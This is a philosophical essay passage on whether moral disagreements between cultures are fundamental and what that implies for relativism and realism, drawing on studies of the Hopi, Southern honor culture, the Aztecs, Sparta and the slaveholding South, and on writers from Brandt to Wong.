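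Moral realists explain disagreements away by pointing to differences in circumstances and factual beliefs, and to self-interest, which may make people resist a view that would disadvantage them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) mentions self-interest as a possible reason why people disagree more about ethics than about other subjects. People may also reason badly, out of prejudice, lack of imagination or too little thought. Richard Boyd went furthest, claiming that agreement on non-moral issues "would eliminate almost all disagreement" about everyday moral ones.

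To show that a disagreement is fundamental, researchers have to rule out all of these explanations. According to the American philosopher Richard Brandt, people's attitudes would be a fair test if the people were impartial, fully informed and vividly aware of the relevant facts, and free from abnormal states such as insanity, exhaustion or depression. Researchers can't put two societies into these conditions, but they can look for disagreements in which both sides already seem close to meeting them.

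A critic who calls one side irrational needs evidence other than the disputed opinion itself. Otherwise, the critic is assuming that anyone who disagrees must be irrational. Philosophers also dispute what counts as an error. Many think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think it helps people notice what matters. Until they settle such questions, any confident estimate of how much moral disagreement is fundamental may be premature.

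### Hopi children and captured birds

Most ethnographies cannot settle whether a disagreement is about facts or values, because they seldom record whether an unfamiliar moral judgment rests on a different factual belief. Brandt therefore did his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, and published the results in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long. "Sometimes they get tired and die," one Hopi told him. "Nobody objects to this."

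Brandt looked for a belief that would explain why the Hopi tolerated treatment of animals that would disturb many other Americans. The Hopi did not think that animals were unable to feel pain, or that animals would be rewarded after death for their suffering. The philosophers Doris and Stich add that, according to Brandt, the Hopi apparently regarded animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that the uncertainties of fieldwork made it hard to be confident.

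Brandt's evidence is much better than a traveller's report of a strange custom, but he could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about. The remark about the birds comes from one person, and it describes what adults tolerate in children, which may differ from what they would accept from each other. The comparison also depends on the choice of animals. White Americans who would have stopped a child from tormenting a bird also trapped animals for fur and ate meat from slaughterhouses.

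People can also know that a bird feels pain without picturing the pain, and Brandt's conditions require vivid awareness. Hopi adults who dwelt on the bird's suffering might have stopped the game, just as Americans who dwelt on slaughterhouses might have given up meat. Interviews can establish what people believe about pain but are a poor way to find out how vividly they imagine it.

### Insults in the American South

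John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias looked for fundamental disagreement within the United States. They used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) on the "culture of honor" among white southerners, in which a man must answer an insult, violently if necessary, or lose his reputation for strength. Nisbett and Cohen trace this culture to herders from remote parts of Britain who settled in the South. Because thieves can take herds but not land, herders in places where the law is weak protect their property by being known as dangerous to cross.

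The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* reports that, in surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and to say that a man who did not respond violently was "not much of a man". It also reports that white men in the South were much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that began as arguments, but no more likely to be involved in killings during robberies or other serious crimes.

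In one experiment, researchers wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a hard-working 27-year-old with a single conviction. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but the two groups treated the thief alike. One southern employer told the killer that anyone could have been in his situation.

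In another experiment, a man working for the researchers bumped into some white male students in a corridor and swore at them. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in the insulted southerners, about 35% in the insulted northerners, and about 40% in students who were not insulted. Testosterone rose by about 14% in the insulted southerners and 5% in the insulted northerners.

Doris and Plakias argue that none of the usual explanations accounts for this disagreement. Southerners have no obvious economic interest in being quick to fight, and they seem willing to let other people do the same. Both groups know what an insult is, and nothing suggests that southerners reason poorly. Doris and Plakias conclude that the disagreement would probably survive ideal conditions. If even northerners and southerners would go on disagreeing, peoples with less in common probably would too.

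The hormone results add little to this argument, because a man can be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to hit anyone. The employers' sympathy is also ambiguous. Brian Leiter, and separately Fraser and Hauser, object that southerners may only be more willing to forgive such violence, or may condemn it less strongly, without disagreeing about whether it is permissible. The surveys come closest to measuring moral judgments, but they too mostly show a difference in degree.

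Doris and Plakias may also have overlooked a factual difference in how much a man loses by backing down. If his neighbours despise men who let insults pass, a southerner who does so loses respect that a northerner would keep. This contempt would explain why southerners still retaliate even though the herds have mostly gone. It is less clear why the neighbours feel contempt in the first place, and the difference in values may lie there.

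### Framing an innocent man

Doris and Plakias's other main example comes from unpublished research by Peng and colleagues, described in Fitzpatrick's *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (2014). Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that framing him was wrong. The Chinese students tended to say that it was right, and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

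The researchers also asked factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and the two groups gave similar answers. Most cross-cultural studies lack this useful check, but it covers only part of what might matter. Students may still have disagreed about things the story left out, such as whether the truth would come out later or whether officials who frame one man will go on to frame others. Similarly, the Yali of Indonesian Papua seem to have judged the trolley problem by the revenge killings they expected to follow, which were not part of the story.

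Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople, which suggests that the students also saw the innocent man's punishment as a wrong that somebody had to answer for. Both groups seem to have valued his liberty and the peace of the town, but weighed them differently. Fitzpatrick thinks this is arguably less troubling for realists than a disagreement about basic values. But *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, argues against defending realism on the grounds that the two sides in a dispute agree about values. A difference in how people rank values can also be fundamental, and in this case it determines whether the innocent man goes to prison.

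Fitzpatrick's main objection applies to both of Doris and Plakias's examples. He argues that people absorb most of their moral norms from those around them without noticing, apply them quickly, and rarely examine them. The students and employers were probably reporting such judgments, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would think after careful reflection. He does not claim that such reflection would end the disagreements. He also accepts that his point weakens the evidence for agreement, since two societies may agree only because both inherited the same unexamined norm.

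Fraser and Hauser think the Maya provide a better example of a disagreement about values. Rural Maya in the Mexican state of Chiapas judged that causing harm by acting was no worse than causing the same harm by failing to act, while Maya in a nearby town and Western internet users considered the act substantially worse. This difference is harder to explain by strength of feeling, because one group draws a moral distinction that the other doesn't. Since the townspeople were also Maya, the cause may be the rural way of life. But villagers who depend on each other for help may have obligations that townspeople lack, in which case the two groups could again be applying the same value in different circumstances.

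### How much agreement understanding requires

None of these researchers found a people whose values were the reverse of everyone else's. If Donald Davidson was right that translation depends on broad agreement, nobody could find one. An interpreter who thought that a people praised treachery and despised kindness should suspect she had confused their words for "good" and "bad".

The Aztecs are a good test of Davidson's argument. Translators can tell which Nahuatl words express praise partly because the Aztecs used them for conduct that other people also praise, such as modesty and hard work. Davidson predicted this kind of broad agreement, and the Aztecs shared it even though they killed hundreds of people a year for the gods in Tenochtitlan. His argument makes a complete reversal of values very unlikely, but it allows for disagreement over something as serious as human sacrifice.

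The argument also concerns how many judgments people share, not how important they are. John C. Calhoun and Frederick Douglass would have agreed about most promises, debts and broken confidences. If they had agreed on 99 of 100 moral questions, the remaining one could have been whether anyone could rightfully own Douglass. Counting agreements therefore cannot refute descriptive relativism.

Relativists have also used a principle like Davidson's. Dogramaci (2021) discusses arguments by Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street, who assume that interpreters should, within limits, credit speakers with as many true beliefs as possible. Suppose two peoples apply their words for "right" to different acts. Interpreters can count both peoples as mostly correct by saying that each word refers to a different standard, which leads towards relativism. Dogramaci rejects these arguments and defends realism, but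 the dispute shows that the need for charitable translation does not by itself favour either side.

### Whether two peoples are judging the same act

Michele Moody-Adams raises a different problem, which she applies to Brandt. Like Karl Duncker, she holds that the meaning of what people do and say depends on their culture. An outsider therefore cannot be certain that two peoples who seem to disagree are talking about the same thing. Perhaps Hopi adults did not see the children's rough play as cruelty, and so were not approving of what an American would condemn. She calls this difficulty "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found an unresolvable moral disagreement between cultures.

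Doris, Stich and their co-authors reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that careful observation and interviews can tell us a great deal about what an act means to people. They add that if the difficulty could not be overcome, it would count equally against the claim that cultures agree. If we cannot know whether the Hopi and white Americans disagree about cruelty, we also cannot know whether the Aztecs and modern parents agree about humility.

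The objection is most convincing when the victim understands the act in the same way as the person doing it. In Duncker's example, an old parent and a son may both see the killing as a release from suffering. Some Mexica captives may have understood their deaths much as the priests did. But others had to be dragged up the steps, and the helots in Thucydides's massacre thought Sparta was about to free them. The birds in the Hopi children's game could not understand it at all. A critic can learn exactly what these acts meant to the people who did them and still object on behalf of the victims.

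### Shared impulses and different principles

Scott Alexander, author of the blog Slate Star Codex, makes a different case for shared values in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018). He was answering another blogger, Ozy, who thought American conservatives had different values, not just different ideas about how to reach common goals. In Alexander's heavily edited quotation, Ozy calls about half the country evil by Ozy's own values, and therefore wants to shame people for expressing conservative values and to indoctrinate their children. Alexander also quotes a commenter who considered it indefensible to think that one person's interests matter intrinsically more than another's.

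Alexander accepts the distinction between facts and values, and agrees that two agents with different fixed goals, like the agents in economic models or an AI built to produce paperclips, would have no common ground. But he thinks people rarely have such fixed goals. In his view, they start with a jumble of impulses, extract principles from it afterwards, and apply those principles only loosely.

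Alexander's main example is foreign aid. Some Americans say that a country should look after only its own citizens, and others say that foreigners should count equally. But he has never heard anyone in the second group seriously propose moving most of the budget for poor Americans' health care to clinics in Africa, where the money would go further. And people in the first group supported sending help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami. He therefore pictures opinion as a bell curve, with a few perfectly consistent people at each end and nearly everyone else in between.

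He also imagines two men who both care more about their wives than about strangers and both give a little money to Africa. One treats his marriage as the exception and concludes that we should help everyone equally. The other treats the donation as the exception and concludes that we should put those closest to us first. They behave the same way but now hold opposite principles. As further evidence that people adopt convenient principles, Alexander notes that many American liberals and conservatives changed their minds about immigration within about a decade as party politics changed. In a follow-up, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018), he suggests that people need rules of thumb to get past difficult philosophical questions, and that these harden into different values.

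Alexander and a former girlfriend agreed about almost every political question, but a dozen debates brought them no closer to agreeing on whether it is good to create additional happy people. He infers that fundamental differences in values exist but do not match the divisions between political groups. Schwitzgebel similarly found wide moral disagreement within both ancient China and the United States.

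His argument works well against the idea that opposing groups have nothing to say to each other. Southern history gives his argument some support, since southern politicians went from calling slavery a necessary evil to calling it a positive good within a few decades, while their interest in keeping slaves stayed the same. But Alexander sometimes overstates how common shared values are by counting too much as fact. He lists the belief that a religion encodes "a uniquely socially beneficial way of life" as a factual belief, although it depends on what one considers beneficial. Nearly everyone on his curve disagrees about how much to help foreigners, though nobody on it proposes to enslave them. He also concedes that a gradual difference in values is still a difference.

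### Three societies compared

The table sets out the case for shared values in Sparta, Tenochtitlan and the slaveholding South, and what is left over in each.

| | Sparta | The Aztecs | The white South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Courage, respect for elders, restraint towards beaten enemies | Devotion to children, modesty, hard work, condemnation of murder and theft | Protection of the weak, Christian duty, equality before the law among white people |
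| False beliefs relied on | Few, perhaps that a declaration of war prevented religious pollution | That the gods needed human blood to keep the sun moving and send rain | That black people were naturally inferior and content as slaves, and that Noah's curse applied to them |
| Scope of moral concern | Full for citizens, very little for helots | Broad within the city, but captives, slaves and some children could die for everyone else | Full for white people, limited and unreliable for slaves |
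| Who gained | Citizens, who lived on the helots' labour | Rulers and priests, whose power the ceremonies supported | Slaveholders most, though other white people gained status |
| Known dissent | Helot revolts and critics elsewhere in Greece | No reliable record | Slaves, free black writers and some white southerners |
| What remains unexplained | Why citizens thought they could keep helots in bondage and humiliate them | Why other people should pay a debt that everybody owed | Why lower ability would justify owning someone, and only if that person was black |

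All three societies have ordinary values, but those values don't explain the institution that made each society notorious. In each case, the unexplained part concerns what one group may do to another for its own benefit, and the people who were harmed had no say in the decision.

The societies differ most in how much of their killing false beliefs explain. If the Aztecs had stopped believing that the sun needed blood, they would have lost their stated reason for sacrificing people, although rulers might still have wanted to frighten their enemies. But it is hard to name a factual discovery that would have led the Spartans to free the helots. The Spartans killed helots partly because they believed, correctly, that the helots were numerous and wanted their freedom.

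The South lies between these two. White southerners relied heavily on false beliefs about race, but their laws against teaching slaves to read helped sustain those beliefs. The South also has by far the fullest record of dissent. This may be because southern values were easier to turn against slavery, since its defenders and critics appealed to the same Bible and the same Declaration of Independence. It may also be only because more people could write and more of their books survive.

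### Whom a moral code protects

In all three societies, whether the disagreement is about facts or values depends on why people exclude others from moral concern. It is about facts if they exclude others only because they believe something false about them, and about values if they would still exclude them without that belief.

People can exclude others from moral concern without holding false beliefs about them. Roman slaveholders did not need a theory that their slaves were inferior. The Spartans can hardly have thought helots incapable of courage, since in Thucydides's account they picked out the bravest to kill. If Brandt understood them correctly, the Hopi thought animals closer to people than white Americans did, yet they tolerated treatment of birds that would have disturbed many white Americans. People's beliefs about a person or animal therefore do not determine how much they care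 about them.

It also helps to check whether people apply the belief consistently. Stephens and most other defenders of slavery did not, since they would never have enslaved the least able white people. They had already decided who would be free, and they used the theory of inferiority to justify that decision.

A realist can answer that such people were not impartial. Self-interest explains why Spartans and planters limited their moral concern as they did, and partiality is one of the errors that ideal conditions are supposed to remove. This is plausible for many slaveholders, who would have protested if anyone had tried to enslave them. But the answer depends on what impartiality requires. Doris and Stich define it roughly as a willingness to make the same judgment about relevantly similar people in relevantly similar circumstances. A planter could accept that rule and still say that black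 people were not relevantly similar to him. If we reply that every human being is relevantly similar, we build a wide scope of moral concern into the definition of impartiality, and disagreements about scope could then never count as fundamental.

The Mexica warrior is a harder case for the realist than the planter. On Clendinnen's account, he saw that he might die as his captive would, and he took that risk whenever he fought. He seems to have applied the same rule to himself as to his enemy. His error was mainly a factual one about the sun. But the rule was less even-handed toward the slaves and small children who were sacrificed, since they had never gone to war to take captives.

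A narrow scope of moral concern is at least partly a difference in values. This is clearest in Sparta, where the helots' bondage rested on hardly any false beliefs about them. In the American South, the racial theory made slavery easier to defend, but its defenders were inconsistent, which suggests that many would have looked for another argument if they had lost that one. The Aztecs thought somebody had to be sacrificed mostly because of their beliefs about the world, but they thought the victim could be a slave they had bought because of their values.

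## Whether reflection would bring values together, and what follows for moral truth

Learning more and thinking longer might lead people who now disagree about values to agree, but it might also divide people who now agree. Suppose two villagers both support hanging murderers, one because she thinks it deters murder and the other because he thinks murderers deserve to die. If they learned that hanging deters nobody, she would change her mind and he would not. By contrast, the people in Rachels's example who refuse to eat cows because of a belief about souls would come to agree with their neighbours if they gave up that belief.

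Surveys and ethnographies record only what people value now. Whether a disagreement is fundamental depends on what people would value after idealised reflection, an imagined process in which they learn more, reason better and revise their values by their own standards.

Several arguments about this come from a debate over what goals to give an artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving a very powerful AI the goals that humanity would share if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. In fact he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred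 who hated less would be horrified by the plan.

Yudkowsky does not assume that everyone's wishes would match after reflection. The AI he proposes would act only where those wishes largely agreed, and would have to stop safely if they were too chaotic to work out. The story of Fred and Steve also depends on Fred already disapproving of hatred. A Spartan who wished he were harder and more obedient might revise his values by his own standards and become more committed to Spartan ones.

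### A slaveholder in the present

Scott Alexander's thought experiment in Slate Star Codex seems to favour convergence. He pictures a southerner from the early 1800s spending a few years in the present, where practically everyone thinks slavery is wrong. Alexander can't imagine the man defending slavery for long, but he also doubts that the man would learn many new facts. White southerners could already see that Frederick Douglass was intelligent, and this did not change their minds.

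If new facts would not change the man's mind, something else would have to. Alexander wonders whether he would merely conform, and defend slavery again once he was home, or whether he would notice arguments he had missed and remain a little wiser than his neighbours. The thought experiment supports convergence only if he would remain wiser, because conformity can lead people to accept slavery as well as reject it. Sophia Auld, for example, treated Douglass as a fellow human being until her husband taught her to behave like a slaveholder.

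Alexander also tried the test on his own opinions. He imagined learning that everyone in the real world considered abortion obviously horrible, and thought he would still defend it. A reader who tried the same test stopped being pro-choice. On some issues, Alexander could imagine feeling foolish for having been a liberal if the people around him were conservative, or for having been a conservative if they were liberal. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that people can change their moral views without learning new facts, but it does little to show that they would all change them in the same direction.

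### Whether cruelty depended on false beliefs

A better argument for convergence, made by a commenter on Phil Goetz's essay *Value evolution*, is that people accepted many cruel institutions only because they believed the alternatives were worse. Slavery and gladiators would horrify a modern visitor to ancient Rome, but a Roman visiting us would mostly be surprised that we can keep order without cruel punishments and grow food without slaves. If so, Romans did not value cruelty for itself, and many would have given it up if they had known they could do without it.

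This fits the Aztecs, who thought the sun needed blood, and the Greeks who thought no society could survive without slaves. It does not fit the Spartans who made helots drunk to amuse and instruct the young, or the gladiators, whose deaths prevented nothing worse. Other readers doubted that the Roman would be so easy to please, since a visitor from the past might be appalled to see women in authority over men. One reader also pointed out that many people today think criminals deserve to suffer, and would probably be appalled by a future society that treated criminals with generosity and affection, even if this reduced crime.

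### Whether values change through reflection at all

Goetz himself thinks reflection has had little to do with moral change. On his view, values evolve as species do, by becoming better adapted to their circumstances, and people adopt a moral reform when it becomes economically useful to those in power. He argues that northern American farmers opposed slavery because their short growing season made it cheaper to hire workers when needed than to keep slaves all year. He also claims that new machines were about to make slavery unprofitable in the South.

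His readers found serious mistakes in this history. Cotton picking remained largely manual until the middle of the twentieth century, northern factories could have used slaves all year round, and most tropical colonies in the Americas abolished slavery before the United States did. Economic advantage therefore cannot explain everything. But to cast doubt on moral progress through reflection, Goetz needs only the weaker claim that values often change for reasons unrelated to reflection.

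There is good evidence for the weaker claim. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which once defended polygamy as a religious practice. After intense pressure from the federal government, the church's president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their ancestors did not reach that view by reflecting further on marriage.

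Such cases also make history a poor guide to what reflection would do. Romans' descendants came to condemn slavery and gladiatorial combat, but only after religious conversion, the fall of the western empire and centuries of other upheavals. If one country conquers another, the grandchildren of the defeated may grow up with the conquerors' values, but this does not tell us what their grandparents would have concluded if left alone to think. Nor does the long history of Roman slavery show that a well-informed Roman would still have approved of slavery after long reflection.

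Goetz also argues that a person's values may never settle through reflection, because someone who keeps learning will keep discovering new possibilities, each of which may force her to reconsider what she values. That could happen, but she need not reconsider everything each time. She might keep changing her mind about what makes a life go well without ever again doubting that slavery is wrong.

### Agreement among people with limited power

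Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. They argue that this agreement may not last if advanced technology gives people far greater power, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose and people can value them without sharing the same ultimate goals.

Their example compares hedonism, the theory that pleasure makes a life go well, with the preference-satisfaction theory, that getting what one wants does. Suppose two doctors, one holding each theory, treat a mountaineer with malaria. Both want to cure her, since illness is unpleasant and keeps her from climbing. Now suppose they can redesign her mind and surroundings. The hedonist might give her permanent bliss, in which she no longer wants anything. The other doctor might give her higher mountains and the strength to climb them, along with the cold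 and fear that she regards as part of climbing. Each would think the other had wasted her life, although they agreed about curing her malaria.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far reflected very little. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together whichever way they go. If they each walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction can leave them far apart. The analogy assumes that they choose their directions more or less independently. If both were heading for the same hill, they would end up together however far they walked. Whether moral reflection leads people to the same place is the question in dispute, so the analogy shows only that the similarity of people's values today is weak evidence that it does.

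Agreement in principle would also leave many details open. Even two people who wanted to create as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of mind can feel it, and which experiences are best. They would also have to choose how to reflect, for example how far to trust their first intuitions and how far to move from their present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with different starting points should make all these choices the same way, unless there are objectively correct answers.

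This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree on the best possible future, which is what Moorhouse and MacAskill are discussing. They believe that people have to get many things right for the future to achieve most of its potential value, and that even small disagreements therefore matter a great deal. Agreeing that nobody should own slaves or sacrifice children requires much less precision. Reflection could lead people to agree in condemning the worst practices in history while they still disagree about what to do with unlimited wealth.

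People might also refuse to act on their own reflective conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would no longer think his partner's interests mattered more than a stranger's, but who buys his partner a birthday present anyway. Partly for this reason, they put more hope in bargains between people who still disagree than in everyone coming to share goals.

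### Whether the liberal trend is a discovery

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the convergence has already begun. In *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (2016), he argues that societies have become more liberal over the centuries because liberal values are objectively correct. By liberalism he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting their dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Nearly every moral philosopher today is a liberal in this sense.

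Huemer points out that murder in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Attitudes have changed too. People once admired conquerors and now tend to regard them as criminals. Huemer argues that these changes can't be random, because they fit a single moral outlook, have continued in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. They have also happened much too fast for genetic evolution to explain. He adds that saying culture changed is not enough, because it doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same way.

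Huemer's own explanation is that some people are slightly better than their neighbours at seeing moral truths. They can rarely see far beyond their own culture, but they can persuade it to change a little, and the next generation of reformers builds on that change. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people accepted his view, they found it easier to see that atheists deserved toleration too. Huemer compares this with science, in which societies also began with very different beliefs and slowly converged.

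Alexander replied with a dialogue, *Contra Huemer On Morals*, in which one character points out that important men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties. Nobody concludes from this that ties are the objectively correct fashion. Countries copied them from one another, just as India's parliament owes a good deal to British rule. The same character adds that Europeans spent centuries acquiring colonies before giving them up. In 1750, somebody reasoning like Huemer could have concluded that colonialism was morally right because history was moving towards it.

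The dialogue's main alternative explanation is wealth, which it takes from *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson's response to Huemer. Hanson says that richer nations hold more of these liberal values, that nations acquire more of them as they grow richer, and that a sudden jump in wealth brings a jump in the values. His claim is about whole nations, and he says that within a nation the people with these values are not richer on average. Huemer's earlier objection that rich aristocrats in the past were not liberal therefore does not address Hanson's claim.

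Alexander's character also suggests how wealth and technology could have this effect. Strict sexual rules made sense when nobody could cure syphilis, and became less useful after penicillin. Southerners were strongly tempted to justify slavery because they could grow cotton, whereas northerners had no such temptation. These stories are plausible but easy to invent. The other character in the dialogue makes up an opposite one, in which rich people lose their compassion because they never meet anyone who is starving, and new epidemics make them obsessed with purity.

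Other critics of Huemer also explain the spread of liberal values without appealing to moral truth. Nathan Cofnas attributes it to self-interest, according to Arvan (2021), who disputes this explanation in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars, because such values suit modern economies, or because global trade rewards conformity. They add that many past reforms came about because the people being wronged could protest. Chickens, of which humans kill some 200 million a day, cannot protest.

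Huemer's account has two further weaknesses. National values have recently moved apart on subjects such as homosexuality and obedience, so the convergence is less complete than he says. His account of reformers also assumes that influential, reflective people tend to see moral truths more clearly, yet he quotes Nietzsche and Zola in praise of war, and senators and clergymen wrote the leading defences of slavery. Scientists can test a theory by checking its predictions, but we can judge whether moral reformers were right only by using moral views that we partly inherited from them.

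Goetz goes further and argues that nothing could count as evidence of moral progress. A society that thought other values were better would already have adopted them, he says, so every society will approve of its own. One of his readers objected that for most of history people believed morals were declining. Another replied that those people usually thought their ancestors had followed the same standards more faithfully, not that their ancestors had better standards.

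Huemer is right that the trend toward liberal values needs an explanation, and his critics have not established which explanation is correct. But several of theirs are at least as plausible as his, and none of these requires liberal values to be objectively true. At the end of the dialogue, the character who rejects Huemer's argument concedes that concern about harm may be the moral impulse that prevails when fear and need do not override it. If so, human psychology might lead people everywhere to converge on liberal values as they became safe and rich.

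### From disagreement to relativism

Metaethical relativists usually argue from the fact that societies disagree about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument also needs the premise that many of the disagreements are fundamental. Even fundamental disagreement would not establish relativism, because it could also mean that nobody knows the moral truth, or that there isn't any. Relativists therefore need a reason to think that moral judgments are true relative to something.

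Gilbert Harman bases his case for moral relativism on motivation. He argues that telling someone what he ought to do implies that he has a reason that could move him to do it, and that people generally have such reasons only because they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave. On this view, saying that a Spartan ought to free his helots makes sense only if he is party to an agreement that gives him a reason to free them. Many philosophers reject the premise about motivation, since a thief's indifference to other people's property does not seem to release him from the duty not to steal. Agreements also carry less authority when one side has great power over the other. Helots might have been prudent to accept whatever terms the Spartans offered, but this would not have made the terms just.

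Jesse Prinz holds that an act is right if an observer feels approval of it and wrong if an observer feels disapproval. On this view, "slavery is right" could be true when Calhoun said it, and "slavery is wrong" could be true when Douglass said it. This follows only if feelings make acts right or wrong. If feelings are instead responses to something about the act, they can be mistaken, as fear is when there is no danger.

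Any such view also has trouble explaining why Calhoun and Douglass seemed to contradict each other. If each man's statement was true relative to his own standards, they disagreed no more than two people from different countries who correctly describe their own traffic laws. A relativist can reply that people misunderstand what they are doing when they argue about morality. But then relativism is a proposal for how to think about moral judgments, rather than a description of what people already mean by them.

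Relativists must also say whose standards count. People belong to a nation, a religion and a family, whose standards may conflict, and the slaveholders' standards may not have been those of South Carolina as a whole, where most people were enslaved. A relativist who judges a society by what its basic principles imply, whatever its members believe, can say that slavery was wrong even for the South, given what southerners professed about liberty and loving one's neighbour. This is a good answer for the South, but it is harder to find a Spartan principle that condemned keeping helots.

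### From agreement to objective truth

Shared values do not establish objective truth either. Nearly everyone once believed that the sun went round the earth, and for thousands of years most people accepted slavery. Agreement is evidence of truth only when people would have been unlikely to agree if they were wrong.

Societies may share values for reasons other than those values being objectively true. Rachels explains some widely shared values by what a group needs to survive, and Huemer accepts that evolution may explain why people feel strong duties to their own children and much weaker ones to other people's. Anyone arguing from shared values to objective truth therefore has to show that people can detect moral truths and that this ability led them to agree. Huemer argues that people can know moral truths by reason, much as they know mathematical ones. He may be right, but agreement between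 societies isn't enough to show that he is.

Even if there is an objectively correct morality, people might not come to agree on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that it would probably strike most people as strange or even alien. People might avoid learning about it for fear of what it would demand, or might accept it but fail to act on it. A lack of convergence after long reflection would therefore be evidence against moral realism, but would not refute it.

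### More than one true morality

David Wong's pluralistic relativism combines parts of both positions. He holds that human nature and the purposes of morality limit which moralities can be true. Morality has to make cooperation possible among partly selfish people and help individuals flourish. Any true morality will therefore value reciprocity and leave room for close relationships, such as those in families, where people develop an identity and learn to act effectively. A society can accept a morality that fails to meet these requirements, so acceptance does not make a morality true.

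Wong thinks more than one morality can be true within these limits. True moralities will often share values, such as individual rights and the good of the community, but rank them differently. One society might protect a free press even when it causes social conflict, and another might restrict the press for the sake of harmony. Wong thinks neither is necessarily mistaken. Because such disagreements are inevitable, he thinks any adequate morality will require people to live peacefully with those they disagree with, learn from them and look for compromises.

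This fits much of the evidence from surveys and ethnographies, in which societies recognise many of the same values but weight them differently. But a moral realist could accept nearly all of it and say that both societies' rules about the press are objectively permissible, just as driving on the left is in one country and driving on the right is in another. The dispute depends on whether a society's ranking of values is merely one of its circumstances, like its traffic rules, or partly determines what is true for it.

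Wong's limits are also less clear about how a morality may treat outsiders. They rule out a morality that told Spartan citizens to enslave one another, because it would make cooperation among them impossible. But enslaving helots left the citizens able to cooperate and gave them the leisure to flourish by their own standards. To rule that out, Wong would have to count the helots' flourishing too, and the Spartans would have disputed that it counted.
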